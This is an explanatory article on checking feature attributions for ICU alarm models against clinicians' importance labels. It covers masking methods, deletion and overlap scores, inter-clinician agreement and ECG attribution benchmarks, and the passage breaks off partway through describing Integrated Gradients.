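# Checking feature attributions of clinical time-series alarms against clinicians' judgement of importance

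## How alarm models are explained by masking their inputs

Bedside monitors in intensive care continuously track a patient's heart trace, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and breathing, and sound an alarm when a reading looks dangerous. An *alarm model* uses machine learning to do part of this work. It turns the patient's recent signals into a risk score and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Recent alarm models are mostly neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, so nobody can tell why a particular alarm went off by inspecting the network. The usual remedy is *feature attribution*, which gives each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the score. Clinicians can then check whether the parts with high numbers are the ones they would have looked at themselves. The result of this check is hard to interpret because the clinicians, the model and the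 attribution method can each be wrong.

### The signals and the score

Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers and can end in sudden cardiac death. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2026), in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*, built a network that checks alarms for this rhythm after the monitor has raised them. Its input is the last 10 seconds before the alarm, in up to 14 channels: twelve leads of the electrocardiogram (ECG, the heart's electrical trace), a pulse wave from a light sensor on the skin, and arterial blood pressure. At 250 readings a second, that makes 35,000 numbers. The network outputs one score, which a fixed threshold converts to "true alarm" or "false alarm". Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, use the same public collection of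 5,037 alarms. Their model estimates the probability that an alarm is genuine, and a rule then keeps the alarm, silences it or leaves it for a person to review.

Both models concern events that are already under way. *False arrhythmia alarm reduction in the intensive care unit* (Li, Johnson and Mark, 2017) lists formal definitions that a stretch of trace either meets or does not. Asystole is four seconds without a QRS complex (the tall spike of a heartbeat), and ventricular tachycardia is five consecutive ventricular beats at more than 100 a minute. An expert can point to the part of the trace that meets the definition. A hypotension alarm, by contrast, predicts that blood pressure will fall too low some minutes from now. The event is not in the input, so a clinician who marks the important parts of the record is marking what she takes to be early signs. If staff act on the warning in time,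 the event may never happen, which makes a good alarm hard to tell from a false one.

These models are meant to reduce false alarms. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored every alarm from five adult intensive care units for 31 days. There were 2,558,760 in total, with 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Nurse scientists judged 12,671 of the rhythm alarms and found 88.8 per cent false. Staff exposed to this many alarms stop noticing them or switch them off. But a model that silences alarms may also silence genuine ones, so Li and colleagues grade their system with a score that counts a missed true alarm five times as heavily as a false one let through. On the benchmark's standard test set, Syed and Yasaei's model silenced 74.8 per cent of the false alarms and 1.5 per cent of the genuine ones. A nurse would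 want to know what the model based its decision on when it silenced a genuine alarm.

### Masking

The simplest way to find out is to take something away and see whether the score moves. Call one signal at one time step, or in one short time window, a *cell*. *Masking* replaces chosen cells with other values. In the notation that Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SHAPEX*, use for time series, with small letters for large ones:

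x' = m·x + (1 − m)·b

Here x is the original input and x' is the masked one. The mask m is 1 for each cell to keep and 0 for each cell to replace, b holds the replacement values, and multiplication is cell by cell. If f is the model, the simplest attribution for the replaced cells is the drop in its score, f(x) − f(x'). Calculating this drop for one cell at a time is called *single-cell occlusion*.

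A toy alarm for low blood pressure shows how masking works. Its inputs are mean arterial pressure (in mmHg) and heart rate (in beats per minute), each measured at three time steps a minute apart. The model's score starts at 0.10. It adds 0.02 for every mmHg that the lower of the last two pressure readings is below 80, and 0.01 for every beat per minute that the latest heart rate is above 80. The alarm sounds if the score is above 0.60. The patient's pressure readings are 82, 64 and 60, and the heart rates are 82, 84 and 100, so the score is 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.70, and the alarm sounds. Masking replaces a reading of either signal with 80.

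| Masked cell | Reading | Score after masking | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure, minute 1 | 82 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Pressure, minute 2 | 64 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Pressure, minute 3 | 60 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| Heart rate, minute 1 | 82 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Heart rate, minute 2 | 84 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Heart rate, minute 3 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Low pressure contributed 0.40 to the score and heart rate 0.20, but the single-cell attributions wrongly make heart rate look like the main reason for the alarm. Masking only one of the two low pressure readings, 60 and 64, understates their effect because the model can still use the other. Masking both lowers the score by 0.40, to 0.30. The single-cell attributions add up to only 0.28, although masking everything would lower the score by 0.60.

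Real signals contain a lot of repetition, so practitioners seldom mask only single cells. Netherlands eScience Center's *Masking time-series for eXplainable AI* describes software that masks runs of adjacent time steps together, because sensors usually record at a finer time scale than the phenomenon of interest. The software masks random runs many times, with every cell equally likely to be masked, and combines the changes in the model's output into one map. The user has to choose roughly how long the runs should be, which amounts to a guess about what patterns the model responds to.

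Another approach uses the *Shapley value*, a concept from game theory. It is a cell's average contribution over every order in which one could restore the masked cells. In the toy example, the reading of 60 adds 0.40 if it is restored before the 64 and only 0.08 if it is restored after, so its value is 0.24. The 64 gets 0.16 by the same method, and the latest heart rate keeps its 0.20. The values now add up to 0.60. Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of cells. Huang and colleagues reduce this by masking a few meaningful segments and considering only combinations of related ones. Other methods use optimisation to search for the best mask, and there is a separate literature on these learned masks in intensive care.

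All of the results above depend on the replacement pressure b. If b were 70 instead of 80, masking both low readings would have cut the toy score by 0.20 instead of 0.40, with no change in the model or the patient. Removing a reading always means replacing it with something else, so *GRAIL* (2026) scores each attribution method twice, once with a neutral filler and once with regenerated signal that resembles the training data.

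Masking can also mislead when an alarm is predictive. Such a model usually issues a new score at every time step, and an analyst who masks a whole stored record may include readings taken after the alarm, which could not have affected it. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) found this problem in occlusion, ablation and permutation methods, where attributions for time T were often influenced by observations from T+1 onwards. The same paper reports that gradient-based and Shapley-based methods tended to put most of the weight on the current time step and little on the hours before, which is a problem if the aim is to see how an organ failure developed.

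### The deletion test and the overlap score

The *deletion test* compares attributions for the same alarm by masking the cells each one ranks highest and measuring how far the model's output or accuracy falls. A bigger fall counts in the attribution's favour. In the toy example, single-cell occlusion ranks the latest heart rate and the latest pressure highest, and masking that pair lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.42. Masking the two low pressures instead lowers it to 0.30, so the test correctly rates the single-cell ranking lower.

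Researchers use it in several forms. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) disturbs the ECG regions an explanation picks out and records how far a predicted risk score drops. Huang and colleagues run the test backwards: they mask the *lowest*-ranked steps first, and a good attribution is one for which accuracy declines slowly. *A Self-explainable Model of Long Time Series* (2025) measures the loss over a whole data set instead of a single score. On one set, called Epilepsy, masking its method's top-ranked regions cut the AUROC by 63.53 per cent. (The AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1.)

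The paper interprets this large fall as a sign of high fidelity, but even a model that started at a perfect 1 would end at about 0.36, well below guessing. Removing evidence should leave a model no better than guessing, whereas masking seems to have pushed this one towards wrong answers. One likely reason is that the masked series were *unrealistic inputs*, unlike anything in the training data, and a model's output on such inputs may mean little. A deletion test can therefore give a high score to an attribution that finds the cells whose replacement most harms performance, even if the model did not rely on those cells.

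The *overlap score* can be calculated without running the model. It compares the cells an attribution ranks highest with an *importance label*, a clinician's mark of which cells matter, and divides the number of cells in both sets by the number in either. It is also called intersection over union. Suppose a clinician marks the two low pressures in the toy record. The single-cell ranking's top pair shares one cell with hers, out of three in total, so the score is 1/3. A ranking with both low pressures on top would score 1. Two cells picked at random from the six would score 0.24 on average, so 1/3 is a poor result.

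*EvalAttAI* (2023) describes more loosely related scores for images, which count how many important pixels fall inside a region a person has drawn. It warns that an explanation can do well on these scores while misrepresenting the features the model uses.

### Agreement and faithfulness

That warning rests on the distinction between agreement and faithfulness. *Agreement* is how closely an attribution matches the importance labels, and *faithfulness* is how closely it matches what the model uses. The overlap score measures agreement. The deletion test is meant to measure faithfulness, but it has the flaws just described.

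Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for separating faithfulness from plausibility. They defined plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, which is slightly broader than a match with marked cells. They wrote about language models, but their argument applies to alarms with little change. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Human labels do not help either, because they record what a model *should* use, and explanations also need to cover the model's mistakes.

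An explanation can improve people's decisions without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions with them than without. Similarly, nurses might dismiss more false alarms because the heat maps for those alarms look messy, yet still not know what drives the score.

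Jacovi and Goldberg also note that the deletion test, which they call erasure, assumes that different parts of the input contribute independently. They do not endorse this assumption, and it fails for the two blood pressure readings in the toy alarm. They conclude that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, for a particular model and kind of input, because any summary of a complicated model leaves something out. Some recent clinical papers report the two properties separately, including *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), which uses intensive-care records.

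### From the patient to the explanation

The evidence in the patient should be the same evidence that clinicians mark, the model uses, and the attribution reports. A study of agreement observes only what clinicians mark and what the attribution reports. The cases below show what can produce a match or a mismatch, assuming for simplicity that the evidence in the toy alarm is either pressure or heart rate.

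| What is wrong | In the patient | Clinicians mark | Model uses | Attribution reports | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | pressure | pressure | pressure | pressure | match |
| The label | heart rate | pressure | heart rate | heart rate | mismatch |
| The model | pressure | pressure | heart rate | heart rate | mismatch |
| The attribution | pressure | pressure | pressure | heart rate | mismatch |
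| Model and attribution | pressure | pressure | heart rate | pressure | match |
| Label and model | heart rate | pressure | pressure | pressure | match |

In all three mismatches, the clinicians marked pressure and the attribution method picked out heart rate, but each mismatch needs a different repair. If the pressure reading fell only because someone had raised the sensor above the level of the heart, the clinicians marked an artefact and the label needs correcting. If the model relies on heart rate as a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not evidence of the patient's condition, the model needs retraining or withdrawing. If the model was using pressure all along, as the toy model mostly was, only the attribution method needs replacing.

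The label deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, both because clinicians differ over what to mark and because they may have seen evidence that the model did not. Drew and colleagues' annotators could call a ventricular tachycardia alarm false because the arterial pressure had not changed, or because an alarm of more than a minute had left no trace in the medical record. In the collection that Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues used, only about 36 per cent of recordings include arterial pressure, and their model does not receive the medical record. A model without the decisive evidence must rely on something else, and an attribution that shows this is working correctly.

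Matches are more misleading than mismatches, because they give nobody a reason to look further. In the fifth row, the model relies on the wrong signal, but the attribution wrongly highlights the one clinicians consider important, so the overlap score is perfect. One might expect the last row from a model trained on clinicians' verdicts. The model has learned their mistake, so a faithful attribution matches their judgement and reinforces the mistake.

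In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) give evidence that attribution methods err and that their errors can look like agreement with clinicians. They trained four networks on ECGs, one for each of four heart conditions, and explained each network with 13 gradient-based methods, which work back from the score through the network and mask nothing. As labels they used the parts of the heartbeat that clinical guidelines single out, with cardiologists checking the boundaries. For ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, that part is the ST segment, a low stretch after the tall spike. One method, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, placed 4.6 per cent of its relevance there. A variant that keeps the sign of each reading and discards its size placed 63.8 per cent there, on the same network and the same recordings. At most one of these figures can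 reflect what the network uses. Comparing methods on the same model is therefore an easy way to catch an attribution problem, though it does not reveal which method to believe.

The 4.6 per cent method tended to follow the height of the signal. In two of the other conditions, right and left bundle branch block, the guidelines point to the tall spike itself. On a scale where 0 is random and 100 is perfect, the method scored 95.6 for right and 91.0 for left bundle branch block, but −54.0 for ischaemia. A cardiologist who had seen only the bundle branch maps would have been reassured, partly because the tall spikes happened to be where the guidelines point.

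Gumpfer and colleagues do not claim that their better-scoring variants are faithful, and say they did not test this. They also note that if every method agrees on a region outside the guideline, their comparison cannot show whether the model found a shortcut or the methods share a bias, because the maps would look identical.

### Rival views

Researchers disagree about how much agreement with clinicians should count. Some hold that it validates an explanation. They argue, plausibly, that because physiology is well understood, a model that relies on the signs doctors trust seems less likely to be exploiting a quirk of one hospital's data. *GARLIC* (2026) takes this view far, conceding that it is unclear why its method highlights certain stable readings in patients without sepsis but still calling the attributions "reasonable and clinically meaningful" because stability is evidence against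 deterioration. It also proposes penalising high importance on normal values during training. Agreement would then be much weaker evidence, because the model would have been trained to produce it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that only a faithful explanation can show what the model did, and that a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome because people will act on it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because a plausible explanation persuades people whether or not the model was right. The strictest position is that attributions computed after the fact should not support alarms at all. It extends a 2018 argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who prefers models that are interpretable by design to explanations added to a black box because she considers the built-in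 explanation more faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that the claim that a model is "interpretable by design" also needs testing. Researchers had made the same claim about attention weights, the numbers some networks use to weight parts of their input, until experiments cast doubt on whether those weights reflect the model's reasoning.

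## How clinicians label importance and how far they agree

Whatever weight one gives to agreement, measuring it requires labels from clinicians. Four kinds are in use.

| Label | What the clinician provides | What a researcher can check with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "True" or "false" for a whole alarm | Whether the alarm model gave the right answer | Where in the signals the evidence lies |
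| Marked stretch | The start and end of the telling part of a trace, or a type for each heartbeat | Whether an attribution's highest cells fall in the right place | Whether unmarked parts also mattered |
| Marked item | A tick beside each relevant entry in the record, such as creatinine (a blood test of kidney function) | Whether an attribution picks the right signals | Which readings of a signal mattered |
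| Ranked list | Risk factors in order of importance, as in surveys of anaesthetists | Whether an attribution orders the signals sensibly across many patients | What drove any one alarm |

Some researchers do without all of these and compare attributions with severity scores, or ask clinicians to rate the finished explanation.

### Verdicts on whole alarms

Verdicts on whether an alarm was true or false exist in the thousands, but they are the least useful kind of label for checking an attribution. The best-known set comes from the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015, a public competition to reduce false heart-rhythm alarms. *Single-modal and Multi-modal False Arrhythmia Alarm Reduction* (Mousavi, Fotoohinasab and Afghah, 2019) reports that the organisers released 750 recordings for training and kept 500 hidden for testing. A team of experts reviewed each alarm, and at least two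 of them agreed on each verdict, according to *Game Theoretic Approach for Systematic Feature Selection*. The experts worked from written definitions, such as 17 consecutive beats at more than 140 a minute for extreme tachycardia (*Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit*).

Both of the alarm-checking models described earlier use VTaC, a collection of ventricular tachycardia alarms. Farayola, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings*, report that at least two experts annotated each alarm independently and that adjudication settled any conflicts. This produced 1,441 alarms labelled true and 3,596 labelled false. Farayola and colleagues do not report how often the experts disagreed before adjudication, and the final labels do not show how many alarms were close calls.

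The four nurse scientists who annotated alarms in Drew and colleagues' alarm-fatigue study were unusually well prepared. They all took a ten-week course in reading ECGs and a three-hour certification course, followed a written protocol, and met weekly with the lead researcher to reach consensus on how to interpret the alarms. This should make their verdicts consistent, but it also means they were not independent, so agreement among them would probably overstate how far an outside expert would agree with them.

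A verdict on whether an alarm is true or false can be used to check the alarm model's answer, but very little else. Mousavi and colleagues built a network whose attention weights are meant to pick out the parts of the signal responsible for the alarm. On the challenge data, the network recognised 93.88 per cent of true alarms and 92.05 per cent of false ones. The challenge has no labels for checking the attention weights, so a network that reached the same answers from irrelevant parts of the signal would have scored just as well.

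A verdict of "true" slightly narrows the search for what mattered in the recording. *A contrastive learning approach for ICU false arrhythmia alarm reduction* notes that the event must begin within 10 seconds of the alarm, although the exact moment varies between recordings. The 17 beats at 140 a minute that mark extreme tachycardia take about seven seconds, so an attribution that explains a true alarm of this type by something four minutes earlier is suspect. A verdict of "false", which applies to 71 per cent of alarms in VTaC, does not narrow the search. Patient movement, a disconnected sensor or pacemaker interference can all trigger a false alarm, and the label does not record which of them did.

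The signals available to the experts also varied between recordings, and the experts had to judge some recordings without an arterial pressure trace. Only 220 of the 750 public challenge recordings contain all three signals required for the analysis in *Game Theoretic Approach for Systematic Feature Selection*: one particular ECG lead, the pulse wave and arterial pressure.

### Labels from what staff did next

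An alarm can be true but useless, for example when oxygen saturation dips below the limit for a few seconds and recovers before a nurse reaches the bed. In *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms*, Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) therefore label alarms by *actionability*, meaning whether staff responded with a treatment. They cite earlier work that found fewer than 23 per cent of intensive-care alarms are actionable.

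Their database, from the Charité hospital in Berlin, contains about 13.5 million intensive care alarms. The largest set of hand-labelled alarms they found in the literature had 12,671. Instead of labelling by hand, they wrote rules for a computer to apply to alarms for oxygen saturation, blood pressure and heart rate. After a low-oxygen alarm, the program checks whether staff increased the patient's breathing support within 30 minutes. After an alarm of any of the three types, it checks for a relevant change in medication within 15 minutes. It labels the alarm actionable if it finds either response, and non-actionable otherwise.

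To build the rules, three doctors independently listed the treatments they would expect for each kind of alarm, then merged and discussed their lists. One doctor matched drugs to alarms, three intensive-care specialists assessed the matches, and two experts checked them against the drugs staff had given in practice. Their agreement therefore concerned the rules, and seldom particular alarms. Klopfenstein and colleagues report no agreement statistic, and they list bedside validation of the rules as future work.

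Hospital records also introduce errors. The software's default entry form had rounded nearly 60 per cent of medication times in the database down to the nearest five minutes. If an alarm sounds at 10:02 and a nurse gives a drug at 10:04, the record shows 10:00, and a rule that relies on the recorded time will count the alarm as unanswered. A rule can also count a response where there was none, because staff may change a dose within 15 minutes of an alarm for an unrelated reason. Klopfenstein and colleagues say that they can only presume a link between an alarm and a treatment.

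The team judged that having clinicians label alarms live at the bedside, an alternative to its own method, would give the most precise results but be far too slow for large collections. The clinicians involved wanted precise labels that captured why an alarm called for action, while the data scientists wanted as many labels as possible. The clinicians were right for the purpose of checking attributions, because an actionability label shows that someone responded but not which reading persuaded them to.

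### Ticks in the record

The closest thing to importance labels for whole intensive-care records comes from the University of Pittsburgh, where Andrew King, Shyam Visweswaran and colleagues wanted a record system that learns from physicians which entries to show them. For the prototype that King, Cooper and colleagues (2015) describe in *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of a Prototype*, Visweswaran reviewed 59 past cases as if he were the doctor in charge. He picked out the laboratory tests that gave evidence of a change in the patient's condition or of a new problem. Out of 190 tests, he chose haematocrit (the share of blood made up of red cells) in 37 cases and lactate in two. Because only one person labelled the cases, the labels can't be used to measure agreement or to separate medical relevance from his own habits.

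King, Cooper and colleagues (2019), in *Using machine learning to selectively highlight patient information*, gave critical care physicians a more careful task. It used 178 patients with acute kidney or respiratory failure and had three steps:

1. The physician reads the record up to 8:00 on a random morning and gets to know the patient.
2. The system adds the next 24 hours of data, and the physician prepares to present the case at morning rounds.
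3. A checkbox appears beside every item, and the physician ticks those that are pertinent to the presentation.

The researchers then trained models to predict the ticks. On new cases, physicians wanted 52 per cent of the items the models highlighted, and the models found 77 per cent of the items physicians wanted. Reviewers also rated the items the models missed, and in about 82 per cent of cases they thought that not seeing the item would have had no impact, or a minor one, on the patient's care. The ticked items evidently range from vital to merely customary, and an overlap score gives them all equal weight.

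The group's eye-tracking study came closer to measuring agreement. In *Leveraging Eye Tracking to Prioritize Relevant Medical Record Data*, King, Cooper and colleagues (2020) had 12 physicians review 18 cases, with four physicians assigned to each case, and obtained 68 usable reviews. They report that physicians ticked different items for the same patient, but they do not give a kappa (the usual agreement statistic, explained below). Seven items, including albumin and paracetamol, were each ticked in only one of the 68 reviews, so one physician thought the item pertinent and colleagues looking at the same patient almost certainly did not.

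King and colleagues attribute the differences partly to experience, since some reviewers were trainees and others senior. Experience is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Most of the 11 physicians who reviewed the 178 earlier cases had spent a similar time in intensive care, and the cases were similarly complex, yet some physicians ticked a distinctly larger share of the available items than others. A statistical model that fitted each physician's habits separately predicted which items they ticked with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.75 for a standard model.

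Using these ticks to grade an alarm model's attributions would be a mistake. The physicians ticked creatinine in 59 of the 68 reviews. Half of the patients had kidney failure, and a doctor presenting such a patient will mention creatinine whether or not it has changed, but that does not make it a reason to expect low blood pressure in the next ten minutes. An attribution may fail to match an importance label because the two measure different things.

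### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two clinicians look at a ten-second strip of ECG divided into 30 cells. Each marks 8 cells as important, and they have 6 in common. Together they mark 10 different cells, so their overlap score is 6/10 = 0.60.

They also agree about the 20 cells that neither of them marked. Counting these, they agree on 26 cells out of 30, or 87 per cent. This sounds excellent, but most of it comes cheap, because two people who each leave most of a strip blank will agree about most of it whatever they mark. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

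κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each clinician had placed the same number of marks at random. Each clinician marks 8 of the 30 cells. The probability that both mark a given cell by chance is (8/30)² = 0.071, and the probability that both leave it blank is (22/30)² = 0.538, so p_e is 0.609. Kappa is therefore (0.867 − 0.609) / (1 − 0.609), or about 0.66. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

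Kappa depends on how much of the strip is unmarked. If the strip were ten times as long and the marks stayed the same, the overlap score would still be 0.60, but raw agreement would rise to 98.7 per cent and kappa to 0.74. Comparing kappas between studies with different recording lengths is therefore risky.

Neither number shows what the clinicians disagree about. If each clinician marked one unbroken run of cells, the two runs are offset by two cells, or two thirds of a second. They probably saw the same arrhythmia and differed over where it started. But they would get the same scores if they had agreed on six cells in the middle and each had added two more elsewhere, for reasons the other would reject. The second kind of disagreement matters much more, and finding it requires looking at the marks.

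Very rare marks can also make kappa impossible to calculate. In *Development and validation of method for defining conditions*, two liver specialists checked 40 definitions of medical conditions against patients' records. For eight of the definitions, the conditions were too rare for the researchers to calculate kappa, so they used raw agreement instead, which was over 85 per cent. When marks are this rare, high raw agreement is only weak evidence that clinicians agree on what to mark. If two clinicians each mark a different cell on the 30-cell strip, they still agree on 28 of the 30 cells.

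Agreement also tends to fall as the question gets more specific. In *Clinician Decisions After Notification of Elevated Blood Pressure Measurements*, two physicians read the records of patients whose home readings had triggered alerts. Their kappa was 0.96 for whether the treating clinician had acted, 0.85 for the type of action, and 0.45 for the documented reason when the clinician had changed nothing. Agreement on the reason was this low even though the two had reviewed the first 100 of 162 patients together to settle the categories before rating the rest separately. Two experts who nearly always agree that an alarm is false may likewise agree much less about which part of the trace shows it, so agreement on the parts they mark needs to be measured separately.

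### The human benchmark

Suppose an attribution method ranks the cells of the same strip, and 5 of its top 8 are among the first clinician's 8. Its overlap score is 5/11, or 0.45. A score of 1 is too strict a standard, because the second clinician scored only 0.60 against the same marks. Picking 8 cells at random would score 0.16 on average, so the method's score is about two thirds of the way from chance to the second clinician's score.

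An attribution's score should therefore be compared with the agreement between clinicians. An attribution that scored 0.60 would match the first clinician as well as another competent clinician does, and raising the score further would mostly fit the attribution to her personal habits. If the two clinicians had overlapped by only 0.20, barely above chance, their marks could not have been used to distinguish a good attribution from a bad one.

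CheXlocalize, a public collection of chest X-rays on which radiologists have outlined the abnormalities, is a good model for this kind of comparison. Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience drew the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding in its test set of 668 images. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings, and their overlap with the reference is the *human benchmark*. The researchers scored heat maps from seven attribution methods against the same reference. They also recorded a *hit rate*, which measures only how often the single most telling point falls inside the reference outline.

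The best method overall was Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse heat map from a late layer of the network. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap was 24.0 per cent below the human benchmark (95 per cent confidence interval 18.2 to 29.6), and its hit rate was 29.4 per cent below. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2 per cent. For two findings, the heat maps had better overlap than the radiologists, by 128.1 per cent in the case of consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

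Even the radiologists' best overlap, for an enlarged heart, was only 0.720, but their hit rate was above 0.9 for four of the ten findings. They agreed well about where some abnormalities were and less well about the edges, much like the two clinicians who were two thirds of a second apart. Anyone who marks alarms for this purpose would therefore do well to report both measures. The radiologists also had a small advantage over the heat maps because they knew which findings were present, while the heat maps depended on the model's predictions. To limit this advantage, the main comparison used only images with outlines from both.

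The benchmark cannot be used to tell a bad model from a bad attribution method. The network was very good at recognising X-rays that showed support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the overlap between the heat maps and the devices was only 0.163. The network may have relied on something else in the image that tends to accompany a device, or it may have relied on the device and Grad-CAM failed to show it. The researchers admit that they cannot say which.

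The researchers suspect that Grad-CAM's low resolution contributes to the mismatch. Its maps are only 14 cells by 14, stretched over images about 2,000 pixels wide, and they did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. This counts against the method, although a network might also find small abnormalities harder to detect. The labels could also be wrong, but the benchmark helps check them. Where two separate groups of radiologists agree closely and the heat map is far from both, the label is probably sound, unless all five radiologists share the same mistake.

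### Hindsight

Clinicians usually label stored records, which often continue past the alarm. VTaC recordings include the minute after the alarm, and some PhysioNet challenge recordings include the 30 seconds after it. *Reducing False Alarms of Intensive Care Online-Monitoring Systems* describes a single experienced physician who judged alarms afterwards from charts of the signals and video of the patient and the monitor. Using later information is sensible for deciding whether an alarm was true or false, because a patient who is sitting up and talking a minute after a supposed cardiac arrest shows that the alarm was false.

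For importance labels, the extra information is harmful because a clinician may mark data that look significant only in hindsight. In the toy alarm described earlier, the pressure readings were 82, 64 and 60. A clinician who knows that the pressure later fell to 40 will mark the 64 as the start of the collapse. One who knows that a nurse then adjusted the sensor and got a reading of 81 will mark neither of the low values. The model had the same three minutes of data in both cases and used them in the same way. A faithful attribution would therefore agree with the first clinician and disagree with the second, even though the attribution itself would be the same.

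The Berlin method labels each alarm by what staff did afterwards, so it relies entirely on hindsight. The Pittsburgh group guarded against hindsight in its 2019 task by showing physicians no data from after the "current time", so they had to decide what mattered without knowing how the patient fared.

Some bias can remain even when the future is hidden, because the Pittsburgh physicians ticked items after they had finished preparing the case, and people are not always right about what they relied on. In the 2020 study, King and colleagues therefore used an eye tracker to record what physicians looked at during preparation, and counted an item as sought if their gaze rested on it for at least 250 milliseconds. Models trained on gaze predicted the physicians' ticks about as well as models trained on ticks. But more items counted as relevant by gaze than by ticks, as one would expect if physicians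 looked at some readings, found them normal and moved on. King and colleagues concede that they are assuming physicians look at what they consider relevant.

Knowing why a recording is in the study can bias a clinician too. In *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, panels of three experts labelled ECG strips beat by beat without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. An alarm study could similarly mix in stretches of recording where no alarm sounded, without telling clinicians which are which. Researchers could also measure the effect of hindsight by asking clinicians to mark each record up to the alarm, then mark it again after seeing the next hour. Cells whose marks change between the two rounds are a poor basis for judging an attribution wrong.

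## Labelled heartbeats as a test of attribution methods

Few clinicians have marked the important parts of alarm recordings, but some ECG datasets label every heartbeat by type. If a model has to detect whether a strip of ECG contains an abnormal beat, the evidence should be in that beat, so its label can also serve as an importance label. Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, used this idea to compare eleven attribution methods.

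Suh and colleagues took their strips from Icentia11K, a public collection of single-lead recordings from 11,000 patients, with two billion labelled beats. Each strip has 2,049 readings and lasts about eight seconds. A neural network sorted the strips into three classes: all beats normal, at least one premature atrial contraction (an early beat that starts in the heart's upper chambers), or at least one premature ventricular contraction (an early beat that starts in the lower chambers). It classified about 90 per cent of the test strips correctly. Suh and colleagues separated the beats by cutting the trace halfway between neighbouring R-peaks, the tips of the tall spikes.

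### Three scores

If the abnormal beats in a strip contain n readings, the *localization score* is the overlap score between those readings and the n readings with the highest attributions. The *pointing game* counts a hit if the single reading with the highest attribution falls in an abnormal beat.

The *degradation score* is a deletion test run in both directions. The researchers divide the strip into windows of 16 readings and mask a window by replacing each reading with the window's average. They mask the highest-ranked windows first and plot the model's probability for the correct class as they mask more of the strip. Starting again from the intact strip, they repeat the process with the lowest-ranked windows first. They rescale the probability so that it is 1 for the intact strip and 0 for the fully masked one, and the score is the area between the two curves. A score near 1 means that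 the rescaled probability drops to near 0 almost immediately when the top windows are masked first, and stays near 1 until almost the end when they are masked last.

| Method | Localization | Pointing game | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.109 | 0.186 | 0.004 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.116 | 0.398 | 0.237 |
| LIME | 0.121 | 0.340 | 0.423 |
| Saliency | 0.190 | 0.365 | 0.346 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.224 | 0.684 | 0.885 |
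| Grad-CAM | 0.485 | 0.705 | 0.888 |

A random reading falls in an abnormal beat 18.6 per cent of the time, so abnormal beats must fill about that share of a typical strip. Grad-CAM's localization score of 0.485 means that roughly 65 per cent of its top readings were inside abnormal beats. The figure is about 37 per cent for Integrated Gradients, and for LIME and KernelSHAP it is barely above the roughly 20 per cent for random scores.

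Suh and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM suits ECGs best. They report that its average over the three scores is 18 per cent higher than that of the runner-up, Integrated Gradients. However, their printed average for Integrated Gradients is lower than its three scores imply, and correcting it reduces the lead to about 16 per cent. Saliency and guided backpropagation also have identical scores to four decimal places on all three measures, even though they calculate gradients by different rules, so one of the two probably did not run as intended. Neither problem changes the main puzzle, which is that Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients are level on degradation but far apart on localization.

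### How the methods work

*LIME* and *KernelSHAP* are masking methods. Both make many copies of the strip, each with a different random set of parts masked, and record the model's score for each copy. They then fit a simple formula that predicts the score by adding up one weight for each unmasked part. These weights are the attributions. In the fit, LIME gives more influence to copies that resemble the original strip, while KernelSHAP sets each copy's influence so that the attributions approximate Shapley values.

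Both methods do reasonably well on images, and Suh and colleagues do not explain why the methods did so badly here. A likely reason is that an ECG has many readings, each of which matters very little alone. Masking one of 2,049 readings barely changes the trace, and separating so small an effect from noise takes a great many copies. Both methods may do better on the degradation score because it ranks windows of 16 readings, which lets some of the noise cancel out.

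*Saliency* uses the *gradient*, which is how fast the model's score would change if a reading moved slightly up or down.

*Integrated Gradients* also uses gradients but compares the strip with a baseline, often a flat line. It moves from the baseline to the real strip in small steps, calculates the gradient at each step, and averages. The attribution for reading i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average gradient for reading i along the way)

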